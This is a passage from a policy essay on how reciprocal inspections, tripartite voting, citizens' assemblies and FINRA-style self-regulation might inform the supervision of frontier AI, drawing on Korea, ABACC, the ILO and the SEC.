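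A veto at that level does more harm than one on the commission. A commission can spend months on rules and budgets, but an administrator has to decide whether to inspect a site before the evidence disappears. A state that had secretly tested a bomb could have blocked the inspection that would have exposed it. But the Soviet government had a reason to distrust a single administrator, since inspectors looking for bomb craters might also see military bases.

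The talks failed. In 1963 the three powers banned tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, but not underground, where they were hardest to verify. Each power relied on its own instruments to watch the others.

### The neutral commission in Korea

Paragraph 13(d) of the July 1953 armistice barred both sides from bringing additional weapons into Korea, as Time's *KOREA* explains. Each side could replace worn-out weapons "piece-for-piece" with others of the same type and effectiveness, but only through specified ports of entry, where neutral teams would supervise the replacements.

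The teams came from the four-member Neutral Nations Supervisory Commission. According to Dodis, a research centre that publishes Swiss diplomatic documents, Sweden and Switzerland represented the southern side, while Poland and Czechoslovakia represented the northern side. The two sides therefore inspected each other through states they had chosen. None of the four had fought in the war, but Poland and Czechoslovakia had communist governments allied with the North. The commission had no fifth member to settle disagreements between the pairs.

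The commission's findings went back to the parties. The armistice text quoted by Jonsson required the commission to report to the Military Armistice Commission, where officers of the opposing sides met. That body passed the reports to the two commanders. The United Nations could hardly act as an impartial outsider, because the southern side fought under its command.

The inspections had largely stopped working by 1954. That year the Swedish member told the UN's political committee that there had been no control in North Korea for "many months", according to *Arms Inspection In Korea*, a June 1956 New Zealand newspaper article in Papers Past. Sweden proposed abolishing the commission in 1955. By then both Korean armies had grown, and the UN Command worried most about the North's air force.

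Papers Past's *KOREAN TRUCE SUPERVISION* reported that three inspection teams remained in the South and three in the North in May 1956, when the United States told its allies that it wanted the commission abolished soon. If the Swedish account was right, the equal number of teams did not make inspection equal, because a team counted even if it could not see anything.

On 31 May 1956, three days after Britain delivered a diplomatic note in Beijing, the UN Command provisionally suspended the armistice provisions on the commission's operations. It treated the armistice like a contract, justifying the suspension as a "remedial step" after the other party had failed to comply (quoted in the State Department's *164. Editorial Note*). Reciprocal supervision allows this kind of retaliation, and here it ended the inspections altogether.

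The Swiss and Swedish members also refused an inspection that the northern side requested after an incident involving an F-51 fighter aircraft, according to the State Department's *CINCUNC Views on NNSC and Paragraph 13(d) of the Korean Armistice Agreement*. They may have had good grounds, but once each pair had turned down inspections that the other side wanted, neither could easily present itself as the defender of impartial supervision.

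The limit on weapons lasted about a year longer than the inspections. On 21 June 1957 Major General Homer Litzenberg told the northern delegation that the UN Command no longer considered itself bound by paragraph 13(d). The United States blamed northern violations. The State Department's *225. Editorial Note* records that the northern side accused the United States of turning South Korea into an "American base of atomic warfare".

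A tie-breaking member would probably not have saved the system. A fifth vote could have produced a majority finding that the North was rearming, but of the two commanders who would have received it, one already believed it and the other would have denied it. A vote also could not have shown inspectors what was arriving at a North Korean airfield. The commission continued to exist after it lost its function. Czechoslovakia's part ended in 1993 and Poland's in 1995, but Swiss and Swedish officers were still at Panmunjom seventy years after the armistice.

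### Argentina and Brazil

Argentina and Brazil each built plants to enrich uranium, a process that can make reactor fuel or, taken further, material for bombs. They let each other visit these plants before they had an agency to organize the visits. NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear security, lists a Brazilian visit to Argentina's Pilcaniyeu plant in 1987 and an Argentine visit to Brazil's Aramar plant in 1988. Reciprocal inspections began under a declaration of November 1990, according to a chronology by Nuclear Engineering International.

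In July 1991 the two governments created the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials, known as ABACC. Each country nominates two of the four members of the agency's governing commission, which sets guidelines and appoints the inspectors. The professional staff has six Argentines and six Brazilians, and the secretary and deputy secretary swap roles every year.

The inspectors are employees of the two countries' nuclear industries, whom ABACC calls up for particular missions. Argentines inspect Brazilian sites and Brazilians inspect Argentine ones. They check records, count items, measure nuclear material, take samples, and fit seals and cameras. ABACC's *Annual Report 2024* (2025) gives the numbers for that year:

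| 2024 | In Argentina | In Brazil |
|---|---|---|
| Facilities | 50 | 25 |
| Inspections | 52 | 60 |
| Of these, unannounced | 2 | 15 |
| Visits to check the design of a facility | 39 | 22 |
| Inspector-days | 156 | 387 |

Brazil had half as many facilities as Argentina but more than twice as many inspector-days, or about five times as many per facility. The year was unusual because moving used fuel at Brazil's Angra 2 power plant required inspectors there almost continuously from April to September. Still, equal exposure under the same rules need not mean equal numbers of inspections, because inspectors go where the material is. Inspections have continued at about the same pace, with 119 in 2025, according to ABACC.

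After each mission, the inspectors return to headquarters in Rio de Janeiro and write a report. ABACC uses the report to prepare an assessment, which it sends to the authorities of the country concerned. According to NTI's account, the four commissioners have no part in this procedure. A tie among them could delay new guidelines or appointments, but an Argentine inspector can report a missing container without a Brazilian commissioner's agreement.

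### The danger of going easy on each other

Reciprocal supervision can fail when the two sides are too friendly, as well as when they are too hostile. Argentina's inspectors might overlook a discrepancy in Brazil in the hope that Brazil's inspectors would do the same for Argentina, and both governments could then announce a clean result. ABACC is open to this suspicion because the two governments own it and people from the industries it inspects do its work. Its conclusion that both countries complied in 2024 would do little to reassure a worried neighbour if nobody else had checked.

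The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that inspects nuclear sites around the world, also checks Argentina and Brazil. The two countries, ABACC and the IAEA signed an agreement in December 1991 that took effect in March 1994. Article 2 requires the IAEA to make independent measurements and observations when it verifies the results of the two countries' own system (Centre for International Law, *1991 Agreement Between the Republic of Argentina, the Federative Republic of Brazil*, 1991). According to NTI, ABACC and the IAEA coordinate their work but are supposed to draw separate conclusions.

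Under the agreement, Argentina and Brazil may object to particular IAEA inspectors, but if repeated refusals would hold up inspections, the matter goes to the IAEA's board. Article 15 lets the board act if it finds that the IAEA "is not able to verify" that nobody has diverted material, even without proof that a government is building a bomb. NTI notes that a case of non-compliance would go to the UN Security Council.

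Under Article 15, a failure to verify is itself a reason to act, so neither Argentina nor Brazil can gain much by deadlocking ABACC. In Korea, by contrast, when the northern side kept inspectors from doing their work, the commission could report only its own failure, and weapons kept arriving.

The outside check has limits. The IAEA must keep what it learns confidential, and it needs the consent of the states concerned to publish even summary information about nuclear material. Article 13 also provides special procedures for nuclear material used to propel submarines and other vessels, which must not involve approval or classified knowledge of the activity. This matters for Brazil, which told both agencies in 2009 that it planned to build a nuclear submarine. The two countries kept some military secrets even though they let each other's engineers into their enrichment plants.

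The visits of 1987 and 1988 show that the governments wanted to reassure each other before ABACC existed, so the agency may have reflected an improvement in relations more than it caused one. Nobody can know whether either country would have diverted material without inspections. But ABACC turned a willingness that could have faded with the next election into routine work that has gone on for more than thirty years.

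The willingness probably mattered most, since it came first and the rest depended on it. An independent agency would have struggled in Korea if the North had kept inspectors away from the weapons. But willingness alone would not have reassured other countries about Argentina and Brazil, or stopped a commissioner from delaying an inspection.

### The United States and China talk about AI

In September 2026 Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a dialogue on AI and a channel for warning each other of serious AI incidents. The White House said that what it calls the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Officials had already discussed AI during trade consultations earlier that month, which China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026)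 described as candid and constructive.

On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping humans in command of the technology. He also said the coming summit in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

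Trump and Xi met there on 19 November. Trump announced afterwards that they would create "joint guardrails" for AI, though in September he had been reluctant to add any. He did not say what the guardrails would be or when negotiations would start, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). The Chinese account of the meeting included a promise of more cooperation on AI. Xi called for keeping AI "under human control", according to China's state news agency, cited in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

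The most definite result was the two leaders' agreement, as described by Bessent, that neither side should launch a major military operation without human involvement (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*).

Whether the governments kept to their November date depends on what counts as an exchange. The leaders discussed AI within the month, but news coverage up to 21 November mentioned no separate session of the dialogue and gave no sign that the incident channel was operating.

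Even a working channel would not amount to supervision, because each government would learn only what the other knew about its own laboratories and chose to share. Exchanging test methods would show each side how the other examines models, but not what it found. Neither government has described how the other could check the military pledge, and a general who spends ten seconds approving a machine's list of targets would arguably count as "involved".

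The United States and China are also further from mutual inspection than Argentina and Brazil were in 1987. On 16 November, three days before the summit, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in data centres abroad. Bessent called the American laboratories' lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. Both governments say they want to keep AI under control, but neither has yet offered to accept inspections by the other.

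*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would go much further. The United States and China would each run an independent verification effort, with access to declarations, monitoring data and inspection results. Each would also use satellites and intercepted signals, as it would for an arms treaty. The draft protects whistleblowers. Neither country would need the other's vote to reach a conclusion, which avoids the problem of the three-headed test-ban administration. But if they reached opposite conclusions, other countries would have to decide which one to believe.

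Commercial secrecy would be a serious obstacle. According to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), American drug companies lobbied in the 1990s against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention because they feared losing trade secrets. It also argues that an AI inspection agency made up of US allies is more likely than one that includes China, partly because of fears of Chinese espionage. ABACC's use of industry employees as inspectors would be especially hard to copy, since it would mean sending engineers from a Chinese laboratory into OpenAI. The four-party agreement offers a partial solution, which is to keep sensitive design documents on the premises and have inspectors examine them there.

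The plans Trump and Xi have announced give third countries no role. Trump described the guardrails as something for "the two of us". Argentina's and Brazil's neighbours have no seat at ABACC either, but the IAEA gives them a separate assessment of whether the two countries are telling the truth. The American and Chinese plans include no comparable outside body. If the incident channel had existed in June, Washington could have used it to warn Beijing about the OpenAI agent in the Medicare portal, but Australia would still have had to wait for an email.

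## Votes for the people the rules protect: the International Labour Organization

Unlike the inhabitants of the trust territories, who had no vote on the council that discussed them, workers have votes in the International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN agency that has set international labour standards since 1919. Employers, whose conduct the standards restrict, have as many votes as workers. The ILO is therefore the best available test of what the governed can do when they have votes.

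### Half the votes for governments, a quarter for each side

Each of the ILO's 187 member states sends four voting delegates to the yearly International Labour Conference. Two represent the government, one represents employers and one represents workers. They vote individually, so a worker delegate can vote against their own government.

The Governing Body, the ILO's executive, has the same proportions. According to the International Court of Justice's *Right to Strike under ILO Convention No. 87* (2026), 28 of its 56 regular members represent governments, 14 represent employers and 14 represent workers. If everyone votes, a motion needs 29 votes to pass, so when employers and workers vote as opposing blocs, the side in favour needs 15 of the 28 governments. A new labour convention needs two thirds of the votes cast at the Conference, so employers can block one only if at least about a sixth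 of the governments join them.

Employers and workers thus have equal votes, and governments can decide between them when they disagree, much as a neutral thirteenth member would on a council of twelve. But governments are hardly neutral, because conventions bind the states that ratify them, so the ILO's supervisors examine governments too.

The ILO's Committee of Experts, twenty people who serve as individuals, reads the reports that states send in and publishes observations on serious problems. The Committee on Standards, made up of delegates from all three groups, picks some of those problems for discussion at the Conference. The Committee on Freedom of Association has eighteen members, six from each group, and hears complaints from unions and employers' associations. A union can therefore start a case against a government without needing another government to bring it, and members from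 the workers' group will help examine the complaint.

### The year without cases

Convention 87, adopted in 1948, protects the freedom of workers and employers to form organizations. Leiden Law Blog's *Right to strike protected by international law* notes that 157 states have ratified it and that it does not contain the word "strike". In 1959 the Committee of Experts said that a ban on strikes might breach the convention. By 1992 it had concluded that Article 3, which lets organizations arrange their own "administration and activities", covered strikes.

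From 1989 the employers' representatives on the Committee on Standards challenged this reading. They also denied that the experts had any authority to interpret the convention. The second objection had some merit, because employers have a quarter of the votes when the Conference adopts a treaty but no vote when the experts interpret it.

In 2012 the dispute prevented employers and workers from agreeing on which countries' cases the committee should discuss. The employers refused any case that concerned Convention 87 or referred to a right to strike, so the committee discussed no cases of non-compliance that year, and it did not question governments accused of tolerating forced labour or child labour.

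The governments' share of the votes did not help, because the list depended on agreement between the employers and the workers, and either group could block it, as under concurrent majorities. Deadlock also favoured the employers, because there were no hearings without a list, and the workers wanted the hearings more than the employers did.

Other parts of the system kept working. The experts continued to publish reports, although in 2013 the employers wanted each one to include a statement that it was not legally binding. The Committee on Freedom of Association could still draw on its own decisions, and in 2018 the ILO published a new compilation of them that included a definition of a strike. The Committee on Standards later resumed reaching conclusions on individual cases under Convention 87, but omitted the right to strike from them.

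In February 2015 the government members of the Governing Body sided with the workers on the principle, stating that without a right to strike, freedom of association "cannot be fully realized". But the dispute continued for another eight years.

### From the Governing Body to the Court

In 2013 the employers had argued that the ILO's constitution gave the International Court of Justice the power to interpret conventions, which suggested a way to settle the dispute. On 12 July 2023 the chair of the workers' group formally asked for the dispute to be referred to the court, and the Governing Body voted for the referral on 10 November. The workers could win this vote with enough government support, whereas the list of cases had required the employers' consent.

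The workers' letter had contained a second question, about whether the Committee of Experts was competent to find a right to strike in the convention and to define its limits. That question was dropped from the draft before the vote, which probably made the referral easier for hesitant governments to support but left out half of what the two sides had been arguing about since 1989.

The Governing Body asked the Court for an urgent answer and received it two and a half years later. The Court invited six organizations, including the main international federations of unions and employers, to submit arguments alongside states. Britain withdrew its written statement in October 2024, though it still argued at the hearings, and the United States withdrew its own in September 2025. Both withdrawals came after an election had changed the government.

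One participant urged the Court to decline the case because employers and workers had not both consented to a ruling and a ruling might damage their dialogue. The Court found no compelling reason to refuse, and noted that the ILO's members had made sustained efforts to settle the matter themselves.

On 21 May 2026 the Court advised, by ten votes to four, that Convention 87 protects the right to strike. It reasoned that a strike falls within the ordinary meaning of the "activities" by which a union defends its members' interests, and that nothing in the convention excludes it. Human rights treaties that most of the same states had joined supported this reading, while the drafting records were inconclusive. The Court also gave "great weight" to the ILO's supervisory bodies, but said it had no duty to follow them. This helps the experts, although the Court refused to revive the question about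 their competence.

The opinion does not define the scope of the right to strike or the conditions for using it. Dawn's *UN court rules right to strike protected in ILO treaty* (2026) reported that the opinion is not binding, and Wolters Kluwer's *The right to strike under ILO Convention No. 87* (2026) called it a turning point but probably not the end of the discussion. Employers who accept that the right exists can still contest, for example, whether it covers nurses or how much notice a union has to give.

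Having their own votes helped the workers get out of the deadlock, though it had not prevented it. The ILO's constitution had provided for an outside court long before this dispute, and the workers did not need the employers' permission to go there. An AI council could copy this arrangement for disputes about what its charter means, but it would be useless for deciding whether to release a model next month.

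### Whom the delegates speak for

Each government nominates all four of its country's delegates to the Conference, but the ILO's constitution requires it to choose the employer and worker delegates in agreement with the most representative organizations. This requirement soon led to a dispute. In 1921 the Dutch government rejected the largest union federation's choice of workers' delegate in favor of one backed by three other federations, which together had more members. The Court's predecessor ruled in 1922 that the government could do this. Members of the largest federation could reasonably have felt that nobody at the Conference represented them.

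The rule also depends on unions being free. Where a government controls the only legal federation, the worker's vote may be little more than a third vote for the government. Convention 87 is supposed to prevent this, but thirty ILO members, including the United States, have not ratified it.

Unorganized workers have a bigger complaint. The ILO estimates that more than half of the world's workers have informal jobs, and few of them belong to a union. A street vendor, for example, has no say in choosing the workers' delegate. She probably agrees with the unions about forced labour, but she may have less to gain from rules that protect people who already have formal jobs. Patients and commuters, who are also harmed by strikes, have no delegates either and have to rely on their governments.

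Still, unions have advantages as representatives. Their members can usually vote the leaders out, and their staff know the law and remember the last dispute. The workers' group defended the right to strike for 34 years before it got the matter to the Court. It is hard to imagine a group of strangers without an office sustaining that effort.

### Who would hold the seats for AI

People affected by AI have no comparable organization. An Australian whose health records are on a government server and a translator who is losing work have little in common. A union could speak for the translator and a patients' association for the Australian, but someone would have to decide which organizations count and how many seats each gets. If governments or developers decide, they may choose the critics who trouble them least. Choosing public members for the boards of industry regulators raises the same problem.

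Choosing people by lot avoids it, at least in principle. Landemore, Sorota and Tang (2023), in *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern*, proposed this for AI, and Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale, has since developed the idea. Landemore, in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, published in August 2026, wrote that with a few years to spare she would hold deliberations in as many countries as possible, leading to a global citizens' assembly. Because there may not be that much time, she proposed three stages:

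1. AI companies use their chatbots to ask people around the world what they want from the technology and what it should never do. AI models turn the answers into a draft within months.
2. People discuss and revise the draft with each other online, helped by AI facilitators.
3. Local and national assemblies meet, with referendums where possible, and a global assembly then confirms, changes or replaces the result.

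The following month, a few days after the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had both called for pacing frontier AI, Landemore made a more specific case with Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026) describes the race as a "stag hunt", a game in which everyone does best by cooperating but nobody wants to be the only one who does. The hunters can catch a stag only if all of them hold their positions. A hunter who doesn't trust the others to stay will leave to catch a hare, a smaller but certain meal.

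Suppose slowing down together is worth 4 to each of two countries. Racing is worth 3 to a country if the other slows down and 2 if both race, while slowing down alone is worth 0. If a country thinks the other will slow down with probability *p*, it can expect 4*p* from slowing down and 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + *p* from racing. Slowing down is therefore better when *p* is above 2/3. A country needs good reason to trust its rival, but it does not need a world government to force the rival to slow down.

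Landemore argues that this trust requires verification and a witness whom all sides find credible. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised outside evaluators much the same access to their systems as an employee has. But evaluators cannot reassure a rival company, let alone a rival government, if the laboratories engage them and define the risk thresholds they apply. She proposes a citizens' assembly that represents the diversity of humanity and is independent of both laboratories and governments.

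The argument depends on the payoffs. If racing while the other country slows down is worth 5 instead of 3, racing is always better, and no witness will change that. Austin quotes an official of the US Federal Trade Commission who said that the country "absolutely" needed to win the race, and recounts that President Trump threatened AI companies with prosecution and regulation if they tried to slow down. An official who was only afraid that China would race might talk the same way, so such statements do not show which payoffs Washington thinks it faces.

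### Expertise, selection and authority

A precedent from Cambridge, Massachusetts, helps answer the objection that people chosen at random know too little about AI. In 1976, residents there argued over whether Harvard should build a laboratory for recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different species. Observer's *When the Future Came to City Hall* (2026) describes how the city gave the question to a board of residents that included a nurse, a nun and an engineer. After months of hearings, they let the research go ahead with safeguards much like those scientists had recommended the year before. The board evidently understood the evidence, though a sceptic could reply that it took months to reach roughly what the experts had already proposed. Residents may still have trusted the answer more coming from their neighbours.

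On the podcast *Scaling Laws*, Landemore (2026) discussed with the lawyer Kevin Frazier why decisions about AI's purpose and limits should not be left *solely* to experts, elected officials or companies. How much delay people would accept to avoid a small chance of disaster is not a technical question. But the assembly would have to rely on evaluators for technical questions, such as whether a laboratory is keeping to an agreed pace, and its findings on these could be no more credible than theirs.

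*What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* suggests dividing the work to account for this. An assembly could meet before an emergency to set limits on what officials may do, and review afterwards whether they had acted legitimately. Officials would handle the emergency itself, when there may be little time to deliberate.

If organizers drew 100 people at random from the whole world, they could expect about 18 Indians, 17 Chinese and 4 Americans, with a roughly 70% chance of no Australians. That is fair to individuals, but the US government would be unlikely to let such a group judge American companies. Members from countries without free speech might also fear contradicting their governments. The organizers could set quotas for countries or regions, but then they would have to bargain over seats again.

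The online consultation would be biased differently, toward people who use chatbots. Landemore concedes that this would limit its legitimacy, but replies that men wrote most early democratic constitutions without women and that later generations corrected the exclusion. The comparison is not very reassuring, because the correction often took more than a century. She also acknowledges that AI models tend to flatten moral differences between cultures. She proposes having several models debate, so that their disagreements are recorded, and letting people revise the result in the later stages. But a few laboratories would control all the models, so in the first stage the supervised parties would collect and summarize the views of the governed, much as governments once forwarded complaints about themselves to the League of Nations.

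A global assembly's weakest point is its authority. Cambridge could attach conditions to a laboratory because it governed the land the laboratory would stand on, but the assembly would govern nothing. Landemore compares the document she hopes for to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court enforces but governments and campaigners have cited for decades. She adds that countries refusing to take part could lose access to joint safety research or favourable chip arrangements. But the United States would be an unlikely target for the chip penalty because it has great influence over the supply of advanced chips. A norm that takes decades to become influential would also do little to set the pace of AI development next year.

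Frazier (2026), in *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, proposes a smaller body with a more practical source of power. A council of 100 randomly selected Americans would choose three "constitutions", which set out the values an AI model should follow. A developer that wanted federal contracts would have to train its models on one of them. The contracts would give the council some leverage without a new legal duty, although developers could still sell other models elsewhere. Members would serve for two years after three months of training. Experts from government and industry would compile the training materials, so the industry would help decide what members learned about it. People outside the United States would have no part in choosing the constitutions.

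Organizers are working on international versions. *Could a Global Citizens' Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?* (Patel and Wilson, 2025) reported that a global assembly was being set up, with climate as its first subject. In July 2026, a campaign called Citizens' Track on AI published recommendations for including citizens in the UN's talks on AI governance. Its interim secretariat had earlier considered a cheaper format, in which partners hold local dialogues on a common plan and combine the findings in a global report (Connected by Data, *OpenGovHub discussion*, 2024). None of these would give citizens a vote on a body that supervises developers.

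The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* criticizes the focus on random selection, and on deliberation more generally, and argues for attention to lasting democratic publics. The ILO dispute supports this. If the workers' side in 1989 had been an assembly that disbanded after a few months, nobody would have been left to write the letter of July 2023. A permanent assembly with rotating members would partly solve the problem, but each new group would have to learn the dispute from the beginning, while the developers' lawyers would already know it.

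## Regulated firms on the regulator's board: FINRA and the AI bodies modelled on it

American brokerage firms have seats on the board of the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which writes rules for brokers, examines their firms and disciplines those that break the rules. Employers at the ILO, by contrast, vote on labour standards that governments then have to enforce. FINRA is a self-regulatory organization, a private body that oversees the industry that funds it, and it answers to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency.

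In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, published a plan based on FINRA for an American regulator of frontier AI. Within days, Bloomberg reported that the White House was also considering a FINRA-based plan.

An AI body that copies FINRA risks capture, which happens when a regulator comes to serve the interests of the firms it regulates. FINRA tries to prevent this by having more public members than industry members on its board. Public members cannot have a significant business tie to a broker. On 2 November, less than four months after Hassabis published his plan, FINRA asked the SEC for permission to have more industry members than public members.

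### What the dealers got away with

The case for public members goes back to a scandal at FINRA's predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD). NASD owned the Nasdaq stock market and policed the dealers, called market makers, who traded on it. Market makers offer to buy a share at one price and sell it at a higher one. They earn the difference, called the spread, which investors pay.

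Share prices at the time moved in eighths of a dollar. The SEC (1996) found in its order against NASD that by 1990 the association had information that dealers in many stocks quoted almost only in even eighths. When a dealer used only even eighths, the spread between the buying and selling prices was at least 25 cents, while using all the eighths would have allowed a spread of 12.5 cents. An investor who bought 1,000 shares and sold them at unchanged quotes would have lost at least $250, instead of possibly $125.

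NASD also had evidence that some market makers retaliated against others who offered investors a better price, but it did not use its surveillance and enforcement staff to find out whether anyone had broken the rules. It did not do enough to enforce simpler duties either. Many dealers refused to trade at the prices they had quoted or failed to report trades accurately within the required 90 seconds.

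The SEC attributed these failures "in part" to the "undue influence" of market makers in NASD's regulatory processes. It did not say how much this influence contributed compared with other possible causes, such as poor record-keeping. NASD settled without admitting or denying the findings about its conduct.

The SEC found that NASD had made certain firms applying for membership meet criteria that were not in its rules, taken unreasonably long over their applications and restricted what they could do once admitted. The SEC did not accuse existing members of using the process to keep competitors out. But delays and unwritten criteria are what one would expect if established firms influenced who could enter their market, and a body that decides when AI models may be released could be misused in the same way.

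### Half the seats, and thirteen other remedies

The settlement of 8 August 1996 bound NASD to fourteen undertakings. The first required at least half of its board to be independent public and non-industry members. The same minimum applied to the boards of its regulatory subsidiaries and to six committees, including the one that nominated governors.

The SEC therefore ordered near parity, allowing the industry up to half of the seats. It did not require a public majority, although the 1996 case is often described as the source of that requirement. NASD's own reorganization plan, which the SEC (1996) described in a notice the month before the order, went further than parity and called for a board of nine to thirteen governors with a non-industry majority. But "non-industry" was a wider category than "public", and a board of nine needed only two public governors.

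Most of the other undertakings concerned how NASD operated rather than who held seats. Its staff gained sole discretion over membership applications and over whom to investigate and prosecute, so the district committees no longer had any say in whether to start disciplinary cases. Professional hearing officers, who had to be lawyers, would preside over those cases. NASD also had to build an electronic record that tracked each order from the moment a broker received it. It committed $100 million over five years to surveillance and enforcement, and the SEC therefore did not seek a fine.

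If NASD policed its dealers better afterwards, nobody can say how much of the improvement came from the board. I doubt the board seats mattered more than the staff's new independence, because governors who meet a few times a year cannot watch thousands of dealers.

The SEC also made NASD hire an outside consultant to check its progress for three years. In his last report the consultant, Fredrick Werblow, criticized NASD for having too few public directors and committee members. Within a few years of the scandal, NASD was filling public seats with outside directors of brokerage firms, although the SEC had said in 1997 that such directors should count as industry representatives.

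### Eleven public governors and ten from the industry

NASD and the New York Stock Exchange merged their regulation of brokerage firms on 30 July 2007 to create FINRA. According to an SEC notice (2009), the SEC approved a board that balanced public and industry representation.

In August 2026, FINRA listed 22 seats on its board: eleven for public governors, ten for industry governors and one for its chief executive. Member firms elect seven of the industry governors. Small firms (up to 150 registered staff) choose three, mid-size firms choose one, and large firms (500 or more) choose three. FINRA's *Election Notice* (2026) counted 2,847 small firms and 156 large ones in April 2026, so a large firm's vote carries about 18 times the weight of a small firm's.

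The board appoints the other three industry governors and all the public governors from candidates its nominating committee recommends. Investors have no vote. The industry governors therefore help choose the public governors, who are supposed to outnumber them.

The eleven public governors also outnumber the ten industry governors by only one. If all 22 governors vote and a simple majority decides, a motion needs twelve votes, so the public governors need the support of the chief executive or an industry governor. If the chief executive sides with the industry governors, the vote is tied. An earlier FINRA announcement gave the public twelve seats, which with the other eleven makes 23, though the announcement called it a 22-member board. On a board of 23, the public governors could carry a motion by themselves.

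In practice, the public and industry governors do not seem to oppose each other as blocs. The chair is Scott Curtis, chief operating officer of the brokerage firm Raymond James Financial. According to FINRA, the board chose him as chair again a month before large firms re-elected him as a governor in July 2026. At least some public governors may have thought him the best person for the job. They may also have got used to deferring to the industry, though that would be harder to tell from outside.

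A public governor must have no current material business relationship with a broker or a self-regulatory organization, but may have had one in the past. The public governors in 2026 included a former chief financial officer of the investment bank Piper Sandler and a retired chief information officer of Morgan Stanley. The others included two former directors of the SEC's trading division, a former head of Ontario's securities regulator and the general counsel of the pension fund for teachers in Texas. The pension fund's lawyer works for people who live off their investments. The two former bank executives have useful knowledge of how brokers operate, but they spent much of their careers working for the industry that FINRA regulates.

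The Public Investors Arbitration Bar Association (PIABA), whose lawyers represent investors in disputes with brokers, has complained about this for years. Its *FINRA Governance Review* argued that a private body with delegated government power may behave like a cartel, and that public governors who aren't independent enough leave investors exposed. Financial Advisor's *PIABA Says Finra Governors Too Close to Member Firms* reported the reply from FINRA's spokeswoman that every governor, "regardless of classification", has to serve in an unbiased way. That is a reasonable requirement, but if classification made no difference to how governors voted, the board wouldn't need public seats, and FINRA would have little reason to change the numbers now.

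### The filing of November 2026

FINRA wants a board of 13 to 20 members on which industry governors outnumber public governors by one or two. Excluding the chief executive's seat, public governors would hold 41.7% to 47.4% of the seats, according to Bureaucracy Times' *FINRA Seeks to Reverse Public-Majority Governance Rules Imposed After 1996 SEC Enforcement* (2026). Those percentages match a 13-member board with five public and seven industry governors, and a 20-member board with nine public and ten industry governors.

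| Board | Public | Industry | Chief executive | Votes needed if everyone votes | Side that can pass a motion alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2026, 22 members | 11 | 10 | 1 | 12 | Neither |
| Proposed, 13 members | 5 | 7 | 1 | 7 | Industry |
| Proposed, 20 members | 9 | 10 | 1 | 11 | Neither |

On a board with an even number of members, the industry would lead by one seat and hold exactly half of the votes, as the public governors do now. With an odd number, it would lead by two and could outvote everyone else combined. If the present balance were reversed, FINRA could therefore give the industry outright control by adding or removing a single seat.

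The industry could also have majorities on the committees for executive business, finance, nominations and regulatory policy. The nominations committee may matter most, because it recommends the public governors. The audit committee would keep its public majority and its public chair. Governors could serve nine years in a row instead of six.

FINRA mainly argues that the circumstances of 1996 no longer exist. NASD sold Nasdaq in 2006, so the regulator no longer owns a market whose biggest dealers it has to please. FINRA adds that its professional staff decide on enforcement, independent adjudicators hear the cases, and the SEC oversees the whole process. It expects the new board to work more efficiently, include firms of more sizes and types, and make better use of the industry's expertise.

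The sale of Nasdaq removed one conflict of interest, but FINRA still has another because it enforces rules against the firms that elect its governors. The SEC had found that dealers influenced how NASD enforced the rules against them. The argument about staff is stronger, because a broker who wants an investigation dropped gains little from a friendly board if the board cannot drop it. But under the 1996 undertakings the board still supervises the staff, and it could approve a smaller enforcement budget or a weaker rule without intervening in any case.

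The SEC published notice of the proposal on 10 November. FINRA is applying separately for release from the 1996 undertaking, because an industry majority would break the fifty-percent minimum. Both requests were still pending when Bureaucracy Times described them on 23 November. If the SEC neither rules on a proposed rule change nor opens proceedings within the time the Securities Exchange Act allows, the change counts as approved.

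Some of FINRA's critics would rather abolish it than change who sits on its board. The Daily Upside's *Congress Weighs Axing FINRA* described a bill that would move its rulemaking, examinations and enforcement to the SEC. Representative Lisa McClain, who introduced the bill, objects that investors end up in an "industry-run private justice system". Larry Shumbres, who runs a financial technology company, said that the brokers and advisers he hears from would also prefer the SEC, because it has fewer rules. If he is right, the industry finds FINRA stricter than the SEC, which is evidence against the view that FINRA is thoroughly captured.

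The SEC might also lack the capacity. It brought roughly 90 enforcement actions against advisers and their representatives in the 2025 fiscal year, down from 130 the year before, and hundreds of its employees left. FINRA conducts thousands of examinations a year without funding from Congress. A public agency with no industry governors can still regulate weakly if it has too few staff to examine firms.

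### The plans for frontier AI

Hassabis's framework, published on 14 July 2026, proposes a standards body that would test the most advanced models for dangerous abilities in cyberattacks, biology and deception. TechCentral reported that independent technical experts would hold a majority on the board, alongside representatives of the industry, the US government and the open-source community. The developers would pay for the body. Start-ups and academic systems would be exempt.

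At first, developers would voluntarily share each model "for review up to 30 days before release", in Hassabis's words. Once the tests had been shown to work, a model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States. He wanted the body running before the end of 2026, and he expected developers to join partly for prestige, because only important laboratories would be invited to have their models tested.

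Within a day, the heads of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI had endorsed the idea, some more warmly than others. Companies sometimes have good reasons to welcome regulation, and the sudden suspension of Fable 5 in June gave them a strong one, because a published procedure is easier to plan around than an order issued on a Friday night. Their support is still poor evidence that the body would be strict.

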